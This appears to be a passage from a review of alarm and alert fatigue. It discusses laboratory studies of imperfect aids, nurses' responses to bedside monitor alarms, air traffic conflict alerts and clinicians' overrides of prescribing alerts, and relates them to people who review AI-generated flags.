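The rule also helps to judge what Manzey and colleagues call "over-checking", which is checking nearly every alarm at a precision of 0.1. In the groups with a precision of 0.5 or lower, people who could check alarms completed about 61 arithmetic orders per block, compared with about 75 for people who could not. At 1.5 points an order, that difference is worth 21 points per block, or about 0.45 points per alarm. A correct decision gained two points and a wrong one lost two, so B and C were both 4.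 Checking therefore gained more points than it lost at precisions between about 11% and 89%. This estimate is rough because it compares different people and assumes that checking lost the same number of points at each precision. But it suggests that participants who checked constantly at 0.1 lost very few points by doing so, and that those at 0.9 who followed alarms without checking were also choosing sensibly.

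Schuler tested the rule with 125 students in five groups, with the aid's precision ranging from 18% to 67% across groups. The students learned the precision from feedback over 100 trials, and their behaviour moved towards what the rule recommends. Schuler still thinks the rule needs more empirical support.

Schuler also pooled results from 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing another task. For every 10-point fall in precision, the rate at which people followed alarms without checking fell by about 7 points, while the rate of checking rose by about 5. Taken at face value, this means people checked most of the alarms they no longer followed directly and ignored only a few. But the two figures come from largely different sets of studies, and only three studies supplied data on how often people checked alarms. Below a precision of about 70%, people checked alarms more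 often than they followed them directly.

### False alarms compared with misses

Dixon and colleagues compared the effects of false alarms and misses directly. Their 32 students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching for failures on a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. A quarter had no aid and a quarter had a perfect one. For the rest, the aid was wrong in 32 of 80 trials, and its errors were all false alarms for some students and all misses for the others.

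The aid with false alarms had a precision of 56%. Students who used it took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect aid. Students with no aid reported the same failures in 0.91 seconds. The students whose aid gave false alarms still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, compared with 96% in the perfect-aid group. Dixon and colleagues infer that these students were checking the gauge before answering.

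These checks were less reliable than Manzey's. Students also agreed with 35% of the false alarms and overall distinguished failures from normal readings less well than students who had no aid. Students whose aid missed failures did better than those whose aid gave false alarms, and not significantly worse than those without an aid. Each group had only eight students, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

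Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, took a more favourable view of false alarms. Student pilots did a tracking task, which stood in for flying, while an alert helped them spot aircraft on a collision course. One version of the alert gave 10 false alerts and missed 10 of 46 conflicts. A second version, with a lower threshold, gave 16 false alerts and missed 4. The pilots complied less with the second version, but their accuracy and tracking improved. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that a higher false-alarm rate can be justified because misses have serious consequences.

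Differences in precision, the share of alerts that are true, help reconcile the two experiments. Lowering the threshold in the pilots' system reduced precision only from 78% to 72%, whereas the false alarms in Dixon's experiment reduced it from 100% to 56%. When most alerts remain true, catching more conflicts may well justify a few extra false alarms. We can infer little from the pilots' experience about a detector whose alerts are already mostly false.

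Experiments have produced mixed results on whether false alarms also weaken reliance. Dixon and colleagues found that they did, but Manzey and colleagues saw no obvious sign of it. In *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, Chancey (2016) tested 88 people on a flight simulator with systems that were 90% or 60% reliable. Lower reliability reduced compliance only when the errors were false alarms, and reduced reliance only when they were misses.

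People can also react strongly to a small number of misses. Schuler describes an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which a fall in precision from 90% to 70% reduced unchecked compliance by roughly a quarter. Reliance fell by the same amount when the share of correct "all clear" signals dropped from 98% to 93%. Raising the threshold to remove false alarms can cause more misses, so designers who do this may gain less trust than they hoped.

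Wickens and Dixon (2007) reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that an aid does more harm than good when it is correct less than about 70% of the time. Both imperfect aids in Dixon's experiment were correct in only 60% of trials, so the harm from their false alarms fits this rule. But the percentage correct covers all cases, including those without an alarm, and is a poor guide when problems are rare. System A classifies 99% of cases correctly, although 92% of its flags are false, and a detector that never flagged anything would be correct 99.9% of the time.

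### A test with intrusion alerts

Roden (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, studied a task closer to reviewing AI flags. The analysis covers 51 people, most of them students with little security experience, who each judged 50 simulated alerts about impossible travel. This alert means someone has logged in to one account from two places too far apart to travel between in the time between logins. Participants had the login details and a written guide, and decided whether to escalate each alert to a senior analyst.

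For one group, 25 of the 50 alerts were true, a precision of 50%. For the other, only 2 were true, a precision of 4%. The cry-wolf effect and the low-prevalence effect both predict that the second group would miss a larger share of true alerts. It missed a smaller share:

| Measure | Precision 50% | Precision 4% |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts escalated | 84% | 98% |
| False alerts correctly dismissed | 68% | 74% |
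| Share of escalated alerts that were true | 75% | 17% |
| Average time on the task | 14 minutes | 19 minutes |

Roden, who worked as a security analyst, suggests that people who see many false alerts learn what normal activity looks like, so a real attack stands out. If so, false alarms could train reviewers as well as tire them. Roden notes that Sawyer and Hancock found the opposite with malicious emails: people detected them less often when the emails were rarer.

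The experiment is weak evidence for the training explanation. The 98% reflects one error in 52 decisions, and Roden had deliberately made one of that group's two true alerts obvious. The 50% group had the same obvious alert, but also 24 others that varied in difficulty. It would be fairer to compare the groups only on the alert they shared. Roden also mistakenly put all 20 students from one class into the 50% group, while the volunteers from outside the classes, who generally took longer over the task, were mostly in the other group.

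Roden's participants also had to decide on every alert, whereas a busy analyst might leave some unopened. The study therefore measures how well people judge the alerts they read. On that measure, its results agree with Manzey's, in which people caught most of the true alarms they looked into. But participants in the 4% group each escalated about 12 false alerts along with the 2 true ones, so a senior analyst reviewing them would still face mostly false alarms.

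### How far the results apply to real reviewers

The experiments probably overstate how often people ignore alarms when they know a miss would be disastrous. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that their equal penalties may have encouraged people to ignore alarms at moderate precision. But a real reviewer with little personal stake in a miss may behave much like the students. In Chancey's results, trust helped explain the effect of false alarms on compliance only among participants in a high-risk version of the task, so experiments with little at stake may not show how distrust affects real work.

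The benefit of checking may be smaller outside the laboratory. Manzey's participants could settle any doubt in eight seconds, but someone reviewing a flagged conversation may need several minutes and still not know whether the user is dangerous. Dixon's students, who had to interpret a difficult gauge, wrongly confirmed about a third of the false alarms. Acting on an alarm in Manzey's tasks took only a couple of clicks, whereas a real response can mean suspending a customer's account or waking a colleague. The researchers think this ease may have exaggerated how readily people followed the more precise alarms.

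True events were also far more common than in most real review work. In Manzey's 0.1 group, 5% of containers were faulty, which is 50 times System A's base rate. However, the share of alarms that were true was only slightly higher than the share of System A's flags that are true. A participant who checked every alarm found a true one about every three minutes, which may have been often enough to keep checking worthwhile.

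Many real alarm streams are much less precise. For example, the language-model judges that screened an educational product's outputs had a precision of 0.6% before recalibration. Neither Manzey nor Roden tested a precision below 4%, which is hard to do in short sessions. At a precision of 1%, a participant would have to check 1,000 alarms to find about ten true ones. With Manzey's eight-second check, that would take more than two hours without a break, several times as long as the main task in either experiment.

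## Bedside monitors and air traffic control: observed responses

Hospital monitors can produce alarm streams in which one alarm in a hundred or fewer calls for action, a rate that is hard to test in a short laboratory session. A bedside monitor tracks readings such as heart rate, breathing and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when one leaves a set range. Paine, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, concluded that between 74% and 99% of monitor alarms were not actionable. The actionable share ranged from 1% to 26% in adult intensive care and from 20% to 36% on adult wards, and was 1% on the one children's ward with data.

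### How researchers time a response

A monitor's log records when each alarm sounded but not whether anyone came. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues therefore put up to six small cameras in patients' rooms at a children's hospital. They filmed the monitor, the patient, and the doors and windows, and combined the video with the monitor's time stamps. The response time ran from the start of the alarm until the nurse entered the room or looked in from outside. They timed only alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room.

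Reviewers watched the video to classify each alarm. They called an alarm valid if it correctly reflected the patient's condition, and they called a valid alarm actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. A physician checked the research assistants' classifications, and only about 1% of alarms needed a further opinion.

The team filmed 36 nurses in 40 sessions totaling 210 hours, with 20 sessions in intensive care and 20 on a general ward. In intensive care, 75.6% of the alarms for clinical conditions were valid, but only 12.9% were actionable. On the ward, 38.9% were valid and 1.0% were actionable. Heart-rate alarms in intensive care were 95% valid and 1% actionable, so a more accurate sensor would hardly have reduced the number of unnecessary alarms.

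### Slower responses after many alarms

Bonafide and colleagues then counted the nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours and compared nurses' response times after few, many and very many such alarms. Times in the table are in minutes.

| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Alarms timed | Median response | Time by which nurses had answered 75% | Modelled response |
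|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 5.3 |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.5 |
| Ward, 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 |
| Ward, 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 11.5 |
| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 57.6 | 15.6 |

The researchers fitted a statistical curve to the data, and the modelled times roughly double or triple from the lowest exposure to the highest. In both units, the lowest group differed significantly from each of the two upper groups, but the upper groups did not differ significantly from each other. The evidence that nurses slowed down is therefore stronger than the evidence that they kept slowing down as alarms increased further.

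On the ward, the median response was a little faster after 80 or more alarms than after fewer than 30. The modelled time rose because the slowest responses became much slower, with a quarter of alarms going unanswered for nearly an hour. This could have happened because nurses had learned to distrust a patient's monitor, or because they were busy with someone else for an hour. The researchers chose the 80-alarm cut-off to pick out the top 5% of patients, so a few patients and their nurses may account for much of the result.

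The sample was too small to adjust for workload, the patient's illness or any other characteristic of nurses and patients. Bonafide and colleagues call their finding consistent with alarm fatigue and say other explanations need study. They first approached nurses whose patients had the most alarms, and they filmed only during the day on weekdays. The nurses knew about the cameras, but only four of the 36 said this made them respond faster.

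The study also can't separate the effects of precision and alert load. Nearly all alarms on the ward were nonactionable, so nurses who had heard more nonactionable alarms had also heard more alarms overall. If response times did rise because of the alarms, the cause could have been distrust, habituation or lack of time.

### A larger study without the effect

In 2017 Bonafide and another team published a larger study in *JAMA Pediatrics*. They analysed 551 hours of video of 100 patients and 38 nurses on a unit at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, according to the hospital's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* The monitors produced 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable, or about one in 235 alarms and one for every 11 hours of video.

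This time the researchers could analyse many influences together. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) gives an adjusted median response time of 10.4 minutes and reports large differences between situations:

| Situation | Faster response, minutes | Slower response, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Type of alarm | Lethal heart rhythm: 1.2 | Other conditions: 10.4 |
| Nurse's patients | One: 3.5 | Two or more: 10.6 |
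| Nurse's experience | Under a year: 4.4 | A year or more: 8.8 |
| Earlier alarms from the patient | Some needed intervention: 5.5 | None did: 10.7 |
| Family at the bedside | Absent: 6.3 | Present: 11.7 |

Nurses also responded more slowly with each hour of their shift, but their response time was not associated with the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours. The Fierce Healthcare article *Alarm fatigue* obscured this result by attributing the slower responses late in a shift to chronic alarm fatigue, although ordinary tiredness or a build-up of other tasks could also explain them.

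The 2017 result deserves more weight than the 2015 one because the study was larger and adjusted for other influences, but a two-hour window is too short to show what nurses learn over months or years. Nurses with at least a year's experience took twice as long to respond as newer ones. They may have learned to wait after years of unimportant alarms, or they may have become better at judging which alarms could wait.

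In 2015, Bonafide and colleagues suspected that nurses would answer a patient's alarms faster after rescuing that patient, but they had too few such cases to test this. The faster response to patients with an earlier alarm that needed intervention supports their prediction. The nurse may trust the monitor more after a true alarm, or may know that this patient is in danger.

Other hospital studies are inconclusive. Besides the 2015 study, Paine and colleagues found only one that tested whether alarm exposure affected response time. In that study, by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues, nurses on an adult ward took 57.6 seconds to reach the patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds to reach those with the fewest. The number of false alarms was not associated with response time. A 2003 study in a cardiac unit found that nurses with a smaller share of valid alarms responded more slowly, but those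 nurses also had sicker patients.

### Ignoring the right alarms

Nurses in the 2017 study answered actionable alarms in under a minute on average, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The median for all alarms was about ten minutes, and these fast responses barely affected it because more than 99% of alarms needed no action. The hospital concludes that the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter. If staff respond selectively and judge correctly which alarms are important, a low response rate or a long average delay may do patients no harm, and staff have more time for other work.

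The nursing researchers Sowan and Reed did not find the results reassuring. In a commentary quoted by Fierce Healthcare, they called the response times "astonishing" for a leading children's hospital and expected worse at hospitals with fewer resources.

The evidence for the nurses' skill comes from at most 50 alarms. An average response time below one minute could still include a dangerous delay, since one response of ten minutes and 49 of 45 seconds would average 56 seconds. The 2015 definition of an actionable alarm is also circular, which would affect the 2017 result too if the reviewers kept it. If a nurse arrives quickly and treats a problem that would have passed untreated, the alarm counts as actionable. If nobody comes and the same problem passes, reviewers may classify the alarm as nonactionable. Prompt responses would then look more accurate than they were.

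*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) shows how nurses in a Dutch neonatal intensive care unit chose which alarms to answer. The researchers filmed the rooms of ten infants for about 2,400 hours and recorded nearly 6,000 critical alarms. When nurses were outside the room, they came in within 90 seconds for only 26% of alarms. Compared with alarms for low blood oxygen, the odds of a response were about 50% higher for a slow heartbeat and about 65% lower for a ventilator alarm. Nurses were more likely to respond when an alarm lasted longer, and they responded faster to unstable infants than to those with chronic illnesses.

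Most of these nurses considered critical alarms relevant but did not go straight to the room. They looked at a handheld device and combined the alarm with what they knew about the infant. On another children's ward, nurses who explained their decisions aloud said they did not respond to an alarm if it was brief, if they had just assessed the patient, or if family or another clinician was in the room. This last reason may explain why nurses in the 2017 study responded more slowly when relatives were present. It also means some nurses were counting on parents to notice an emergency.

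*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference by severity in 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. The researchers estimated that 100 extra alarms an hour were associated with an added delay of less than one second for high-severity alarms and about 21 seconds for low-severity ones.

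These times measure how long staff took to confirm the alarm on the monitor, not how long they took to help the patient. Johansson and colleagues also could not tell which alarms were true. In interviews, some staff said that frequent alarms delayed their responses to clinical alarms, while others thought colleagues still reacted quickly to severe ones. A nurse compared the situation to the boy who cried wolf. A physician described alarms that went unanswered because everyone assumed they were someone else's responsibility.

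Alarms for dangerous conditions can have very low precision. Paine and colleagues report that in one adult intensive care study, only 0.3% of the 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can kill, were actionable. By the decision threshold C/(B + C), answering such an alarm is still worthwhile if a miss does more than about 330 times as much harm as a needless trip to the bedside. Nurses who hurry to these alarms may therefore be choosing sensibly, even though almost none of the alarms require action.

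### When a delay does harm

Many alarms stop before anyone could reach the patient. The typical low-oxygen alarm in Joshi's study lasted 10 seconds, while nurses who responded within 90 seconds took a median of 55 seconds to arrive. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. A nurse who waits half a minute before responding will avoid many needless trips.

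Waiting may be dangerous for some patients. Joshi and colleagues cite research on infants born at 27 weeks or earlier that linked episodes of low oxygen longer than a minute to death and disability at 18 months. This link makes a two-minute delay much more worrying for such an infant than for a stable older child with a loose sensor, though it doesn't prove that faster nursing would have prevented the harm. Researchers can't estimate the harm from slow responses using only the average delay across all alarms. They would need to know how long each dangerous condition lasted and whether earlier treatment would have helped.

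A small study from São Paulo also gives reason to doubt that staff ignore only unimportant alarms. Diekmann, Fernandes and Oliveira (2026), in *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, observed monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators for 84 hours and recorded 49 alarms. The mean response time was 2.5 minutes, but three alarms went unanswered for more than five minutes, and the researchers classed these as ignored. In those three cases, a nurse called in a physiotherapist after 14 minutes, another nurse adjusted a patient's medication after five, and a technician measured a patient's blood pressure after nearly 14. The researchers do not report whether the delays harmed anyone.

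Alarms in this study were infrequent, at little more than one every two hours of observation. In the accompanying survey, 69 of 92 staff agreed that frequent false alarms reduced attention or response. Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, likewise found studies describing worse work performance and risks to patients. Such surveys are good evidence that alarms wear staff down, but they cannot measure how many actionable alarms staff miss as a result.

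Workload may also make selective response less safe. Nurses interviewed for *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026) said they put emergency patients first when there were too few staff. That is a reasonable rule, but a low-priority patient who unexpectedly gets worse stays low-priority until someone notices.

### Air traffic controllers who acted first

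Air traffic control provides the clearest field evidence against a general cry-wolf effect. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may come too close. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed aircraft tracks and controllers' actions around 495 such alerts. They found that 45% were false, with a range from 28% to 58%.

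Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true, or that controllers at these centres responded later. Good judgement would also lead to more unanswered alerts at these centres. Controllers who answered every true alert and no false ones would ignore 28% of alerts at a centre where 28% were false, and 58% at a centre where 58% were false.

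The controllers could judge alerts well because they were already following the aircraft themselves, and they often changed a flight path before the alert sounded. Since they didn't depend on the system to discover a conflict, false alerts gave them little reason to become less vigilant. Participants in laboratory experiments who could check an alarm before answering it also showed little sign of the cry-wolf effect.

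The findings are less reassuring for conflicts that were harder to visualise, where controllers relied more on the absence of an alert and complied less when one came. This is troubling because an automated warning is most useful when people can't see a problem for themselves. The alert system may also deserve less credit for the controllers' good record, since an alert contributed nothing to safety when the controller had already separated the aircraft.

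Precision was also much higher than in hospitals. Even where 58% of alerts were false, 42% were true, whereas only 1% of alarms on Bonafide's ward in 2015 were actionable. People in Getty's laboratory experiment slowed down at lower precision than this, so the controllers' prompt responses do not contradict that result. Wickens and colleagues concluded that conflict alerts did not need substantial changes to reduce false alarms. The controllers' situation was very different from that of someone who reviews AI flags that are 8% true and knows nothing about a case before opening it.

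The number of alerts also limits what the study could detect. About 272 of the 495 alerts were true. Even if controllers had responded to all 272, the data would still be compatible with a miss rate of about 1%. That rate would be good for most kinds of review, but it could matter a great deal when a miss may lead to a collision. Wickens and colleagues note that some aircraft collisions have been partly attributed to the cry-wolf effect.

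### Deaths and what incident reports leave out

Patients have died in hospitals after staff ignored alarms. In July 2010, an agitated intensive care patient kept removing the oxygen sensor from a finger, setting off an alarm each time, and staff stopped paying attention. When the patient's heart rate and breathing then rose and blood oxygen fell, alarms sounded for an hour without a response, until the patient stopped breathing. The earlier false alarms had given staff good reason to expect another.

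The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, counted 98 alarm-related incidents over about three years, 80 of which were fatal. In 2013 it named alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor in such incidents, according to Bonafide and colleagues. It also told accredited hospitals to make alarm safety a priority, which helped prompt projects to reduce alarms.

These figures show that alarm-related deaths happen, but not how often staff miss an actionable alarm. Reporting to the Joint Commission is voluntary, so the true number of deaths is probably higher. The US Food and Drug Administration, which collects reports about medical devices, separately counted 566 alarm-related deaths. Neither count includes the actionable alarms that staff answered in time, so neither is enough to calculate the probability of a response.

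Dividing reported deaths by the total number of alarms would be a poor measure of how staff respond to alarms that signal mortal danger. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, stored all the monitor data from 461 adults in intensive care and found more than 2.5 million alarms, or over 5,000 per patient. With a national total on this scale, the fraction would be tiny, but mainly because so few alarms signal such danger.

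Investigators also have to infer the cause of a missed alarm after they know the outcome. An alarm-related death may involve an alarm that someone switched off, set wrongly or could not hear. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (2026) cites an analysis by Kukielka and colleagues in which nearly all events with severe temporary harm or death involved human or procedural failures, while the cardiac monitoring technology was rarely at fault. Human and procedural failures include much more than alarm fatigue. Even when staff ignored an alarm, a report can't show whether they would have answered it if there had been fewer false ones.

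Hospitals can measure responses to critical alarms without waiting for an emergency. Researchers have sent nurses' mobile devices simulated alarms that appeared to come from real patients, while discreet observers timed the response. Each alarm is a seeded test case, a known problem placed among ordinary cases to see whether people catch it. Because the researchers know when each alarm occurs, they can count missed responses as well as late ones. But a nurse who has just seen the patient looking well may have good reason to doubt the alarm, so a simulation could make responses look worse than they would be in a real emergency.

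McLoone, McNamara and Jennings (2023), in *Observing sources of system resilience using in situ alarm simulations*, used simulated low-oxygen alarms to study what helps hospital staff respond. The factors they identified were a second notification, teamwork, a view of the monitor from outside the room, and staff already at the bedside. Other people can therefore protect a patient when the assigned nurse misses an alarm. In the São Paulo study, nursing technicians answered 22 of the 49 alarms, nurses 16, doctors 8 and physiotherapists 3. Studies that time only the assigned nurse may overstate how long a patient waits for help.

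## Overridden warnings in clinical software, including sepsis prediction

Prescribing software records what the prescriber did after an alert, whereas a bedside monitor's log doesn't show whether anyone came in response to an alarm. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's record for problems such as a recorded allergy, a harmful interaction with another drug, or a dose too high for someone with failing kidneys. An interruptive alert stays on the screen until the doctor changes the order or chooses to go ahead, sometimes after picking a reason from a list. A passive alert is a line of text beside the order, which the doctor can leave unanswered. Researchers usually count either kind as overridden if the order went ahead unchanged.

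Clinicians override most alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts and estimated an average override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found a similar range, 46.2% to 96.2%, in 23 studies that also covered allergies, doses and other problems.

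Logs can miss overrides. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, read the records behind 382 passive alerts in a Seoul emergency department. According to the log, physicians had heeded 182 of them, but many had deleted the order and then entered it again. The researchers counted a repeat order within 48 hours as an override, and reclassified at least 155 of the 182. An earlier study by the same team, based only on logs, had put the hospital's override rate at 61.9%. The rate in the new sample was 92.9%, partly because the researchers had chosen 20 of the most often overridden alerts.

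### What an override rate leaves open

Let p be the precision of the alerts, r the share of true alerts that people act on, and a the share of false alerts that they act on. Then r is the response probability, and

override rate = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × (1 − a)

The first term is the true alerts that people override and the second is the false ones. Suppose a clinician receives 100 alerts with a precision of 8%, about the same as System A's, and overrides 92 of them. The clinician has acted on eight alerts, but the log doesn't show which eight:

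| Clinician | True alerts acted on, out of 8 | False alerts acted on, out of 92 | r | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every alert correctly | 8 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Misses half the true alerts | 4 | 4 | 50% | 4.3% |
| Ignores every true alert | 0 | 8 | 0% | 8.7% |

All three clinicians have an override rate of 92%. The first is a perfect safeguard and the last is useless.

The override rate sometimes limits r, the share of true alerts that people act on. The true alerts they act on can't outnumber all the alerts they act on, and the true alerts they override can't outnumber all their overrides. If O is the override rate and p is the precision, r must therefore lie between 1 − O/p and (1 − O)/p, as well as between 0 and 1. With a precision of 90% and an override rate of 20%, r is between 78% and 89%, which is a useful estimate. With a precision of 8% and an override rate of 92%, r could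 be anything from 0 to 1. If the override rate rises to 99%, r is at most 12.5%, because clinicians act on only one alert in 100 while eight in 100 are true.

A hospital can also lower its override rate by removing false alerts, even if staff become no more likely to act on true ones. A clinician with perfect judgement would override 92% of alerts when 8% are true, but only 53% when 47% are true.

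### Judging whether overrides were right

To find out what clinicians missed, researchers ask pharmacists or doctors to read patients' records and judge whether each override was appropriate. An inappropriate override is, roughly, a failure to respond to an actionable alert. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

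Multiplying the override rate by the share of overrides that were inappropriate gives the number of actionable alerts missed per 100 alerts. If every alert that clinicians accepted was also actionable, r is the accepted alerts divided by the accepted and missed ones together. In practice some accepted alerts are false, so this is an upper limit. The table applies the calculation to a study of outpatient prescribing by Nanji and colleagues, using the rates that Poly and colleagues report:

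| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts | Highest possible r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5 | 93% |
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 | 78% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 48 | 30% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 53 | 43% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69 | 24% |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but the reviewers' judgements imply that clinicians missed about eleven times as many actionable kidney alerts as allergy alerts. A manager who looked only at override rates would also have wrongly worried more about allergy alerts than about drug interaction alerts.

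Differences in override rates between types of alert may also count against alert fatigue as the main cause. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, argue that fatigue would be a more convincing explanation if people overrode all types of alert at similar rates. Clinicians who override drug interaction alerts less often than other alerts, but are wrong more often when they do, may be underestimating how serious the interactions are. If so, stating the danger more clearly might help more than reducing the number of alerts.

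The limits in the table depend heavily on the reviewers' criteria. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) covered 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in primary care over the same three years as Nanji's study. Clinicians overrode 60% of them, almost exactly Nanji's figure, but reviewers judged 68.2% of the overrides they examined appropriate, compared with 12% in Nanji's study. Using 68.2% would raise the highest possible r for interaction alerts from 43% to 68%. The reviewers reached this higher figure even though they picked overrides from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, whom one might expect to be less careful than average. Reviewers within a study usually agree with one another, but each team writes its own criteria, which may be one reason the share of inappropriate overrides in O'Sullivan's review ranges from 3.2% to over 90%.

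Inappropriate overrides seem to be more dangerous. All five studies in Poly's review that looked for drug-related harm found more of it after inappropriate overrides. In one, from six intensive care units at a Boston hospital, reviewers found possible or definite harm after 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. These reviewers did not know whether colleagues had judged an override appropriate. But nearly all the harm was only possibly due to the drug, since intensive care patients have many other reasons to become confused or develop an abnormal heart rhythm.

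Park's study comes closest to measuring r directly, because its reviewers judged the alerts that physicians accepted as well as those they overrode. Only 28 of the 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant, so precision was close to System A's. Physicians heeded 13 of the 28, so r was about 46%. They also needlessly followed at least 8 of the 354 irrelevant alerts. The reviewers considered 92.4% of all responses appropriate, even though physicians overrode more than half of the relevant alerts.

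The 46% estimate is imprecise. It is based on only 28 relevant alerts, so chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from roughly 30% to 64%, and the reviewers agreed only moderately on which alerts were relevant. The true figure for these 20 alerts may also be lower, because nearly half the sample were alerts that physicians had at first appeared to heed, probably a larger share than in practice.

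Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews, of which ten reported override rates but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. They propose measuring alert fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. This would detect staff whose responses get worse over time, but it would miss a team that ignored alerts from the start, because their response rate would already be low at baseline.

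### Overload or repeated exposure

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for falling acceptance of alerts. Clinicians may be overloaded by too much work or too many uninformative alerts, or they may become desensitised to the same alert over time.

Researchers analysed three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of health centres in and around New York. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders (for example, to give a vaccine or order a screening test) and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. They accepted about a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

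| Comparison between clinicians | Relative change in acceptance of reminders |
|---|---|
| One more reminder per patient visit | 30% lower (95% interval 18% to 40%) |
| Share of repeated reminders 5 percentage points higher | 10% lower (5% to 14%) |
| 100 more visits per year | No significant difference |

The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If the first result is causal, adding one more would raise the number of reminders by 31% but cut the acceptance rate by 30%, so the clinician would accept about 8% fewer reminders in total (1.31 × 0.70 ≈ 0.92). Clinicians may only have time for a certain number of extra tasks per visit.

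But the study compares different clinicians, and those who receive more reminders also tend to have sicker patients. A doctor treating someone with chest pain has good reason to postpone a reminder about a routine vaccine. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for patients' other illnesses, but they had no data on time pressure or interruptions. Visits per year are also a weak measure of workload, because a clinician who works one rushed day a week has few visits a year. The study therefore gives little reason to doubt that overload matters.

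Clinicians who had overridden a reminder overrode later repeats for the same patient in the same year 87.9% of the time, compared with 51.9% if they had accepted the first one. This result can also be explained without alarm fatigue, since overriding a repeat is usually right if the patient has refused a vaccine or had it elsewhere. Ancker and colleagues did not judge whether individual overrides were appropriate, so they cannot distinguish a lower r from a correct response to less informative alerts.

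Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders to test for desensitisation. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated by late in the season. This is weak evidence against desensitisation, since it covers six reminders and 46 clinicians who were already receiving thousands of other reminders a year. They also cite a randomised study with the opposite result, in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

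The drug alerts are an example of how the limits on r can help. Clinicians accepted 0.3% of the alerts, so if 8% had been actionable, they could have acted on at most 4% of the actionable ones. Such a low acceptance rate is compatible with good judgement only if almost none of the 326,000 alerts required a change to the order.

### Override norms

Staff groups can respond very differently to the same kind of alert. Nurse practitioners in Ancker's study accepted drug alerts more than four times as often as physicians at the same health centres, after adjustment for how ill their patients were, though both groups overrode at least 99%. In one study in Poly's review, emergency department staff overrode 94% of drug-interaction alerts and general ward staff overrode 57%. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*,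 found that prescribers who had received 20 or fewer kidney-dosing alerts overrode 70% of them, while those who had received more overrode 90.5%.

Override norms could produce such differences, but so could other factors. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners follow guidelines more closely and have less training in pharmacology. Emergency patients may need a risky drug at once. In Cho's study, causation may even be reversed, with overrides leading to more alerts. A doctor who accepts an alert and changes the drug will not see it at the next renewal, while a doctor who overrides it may see it every time.

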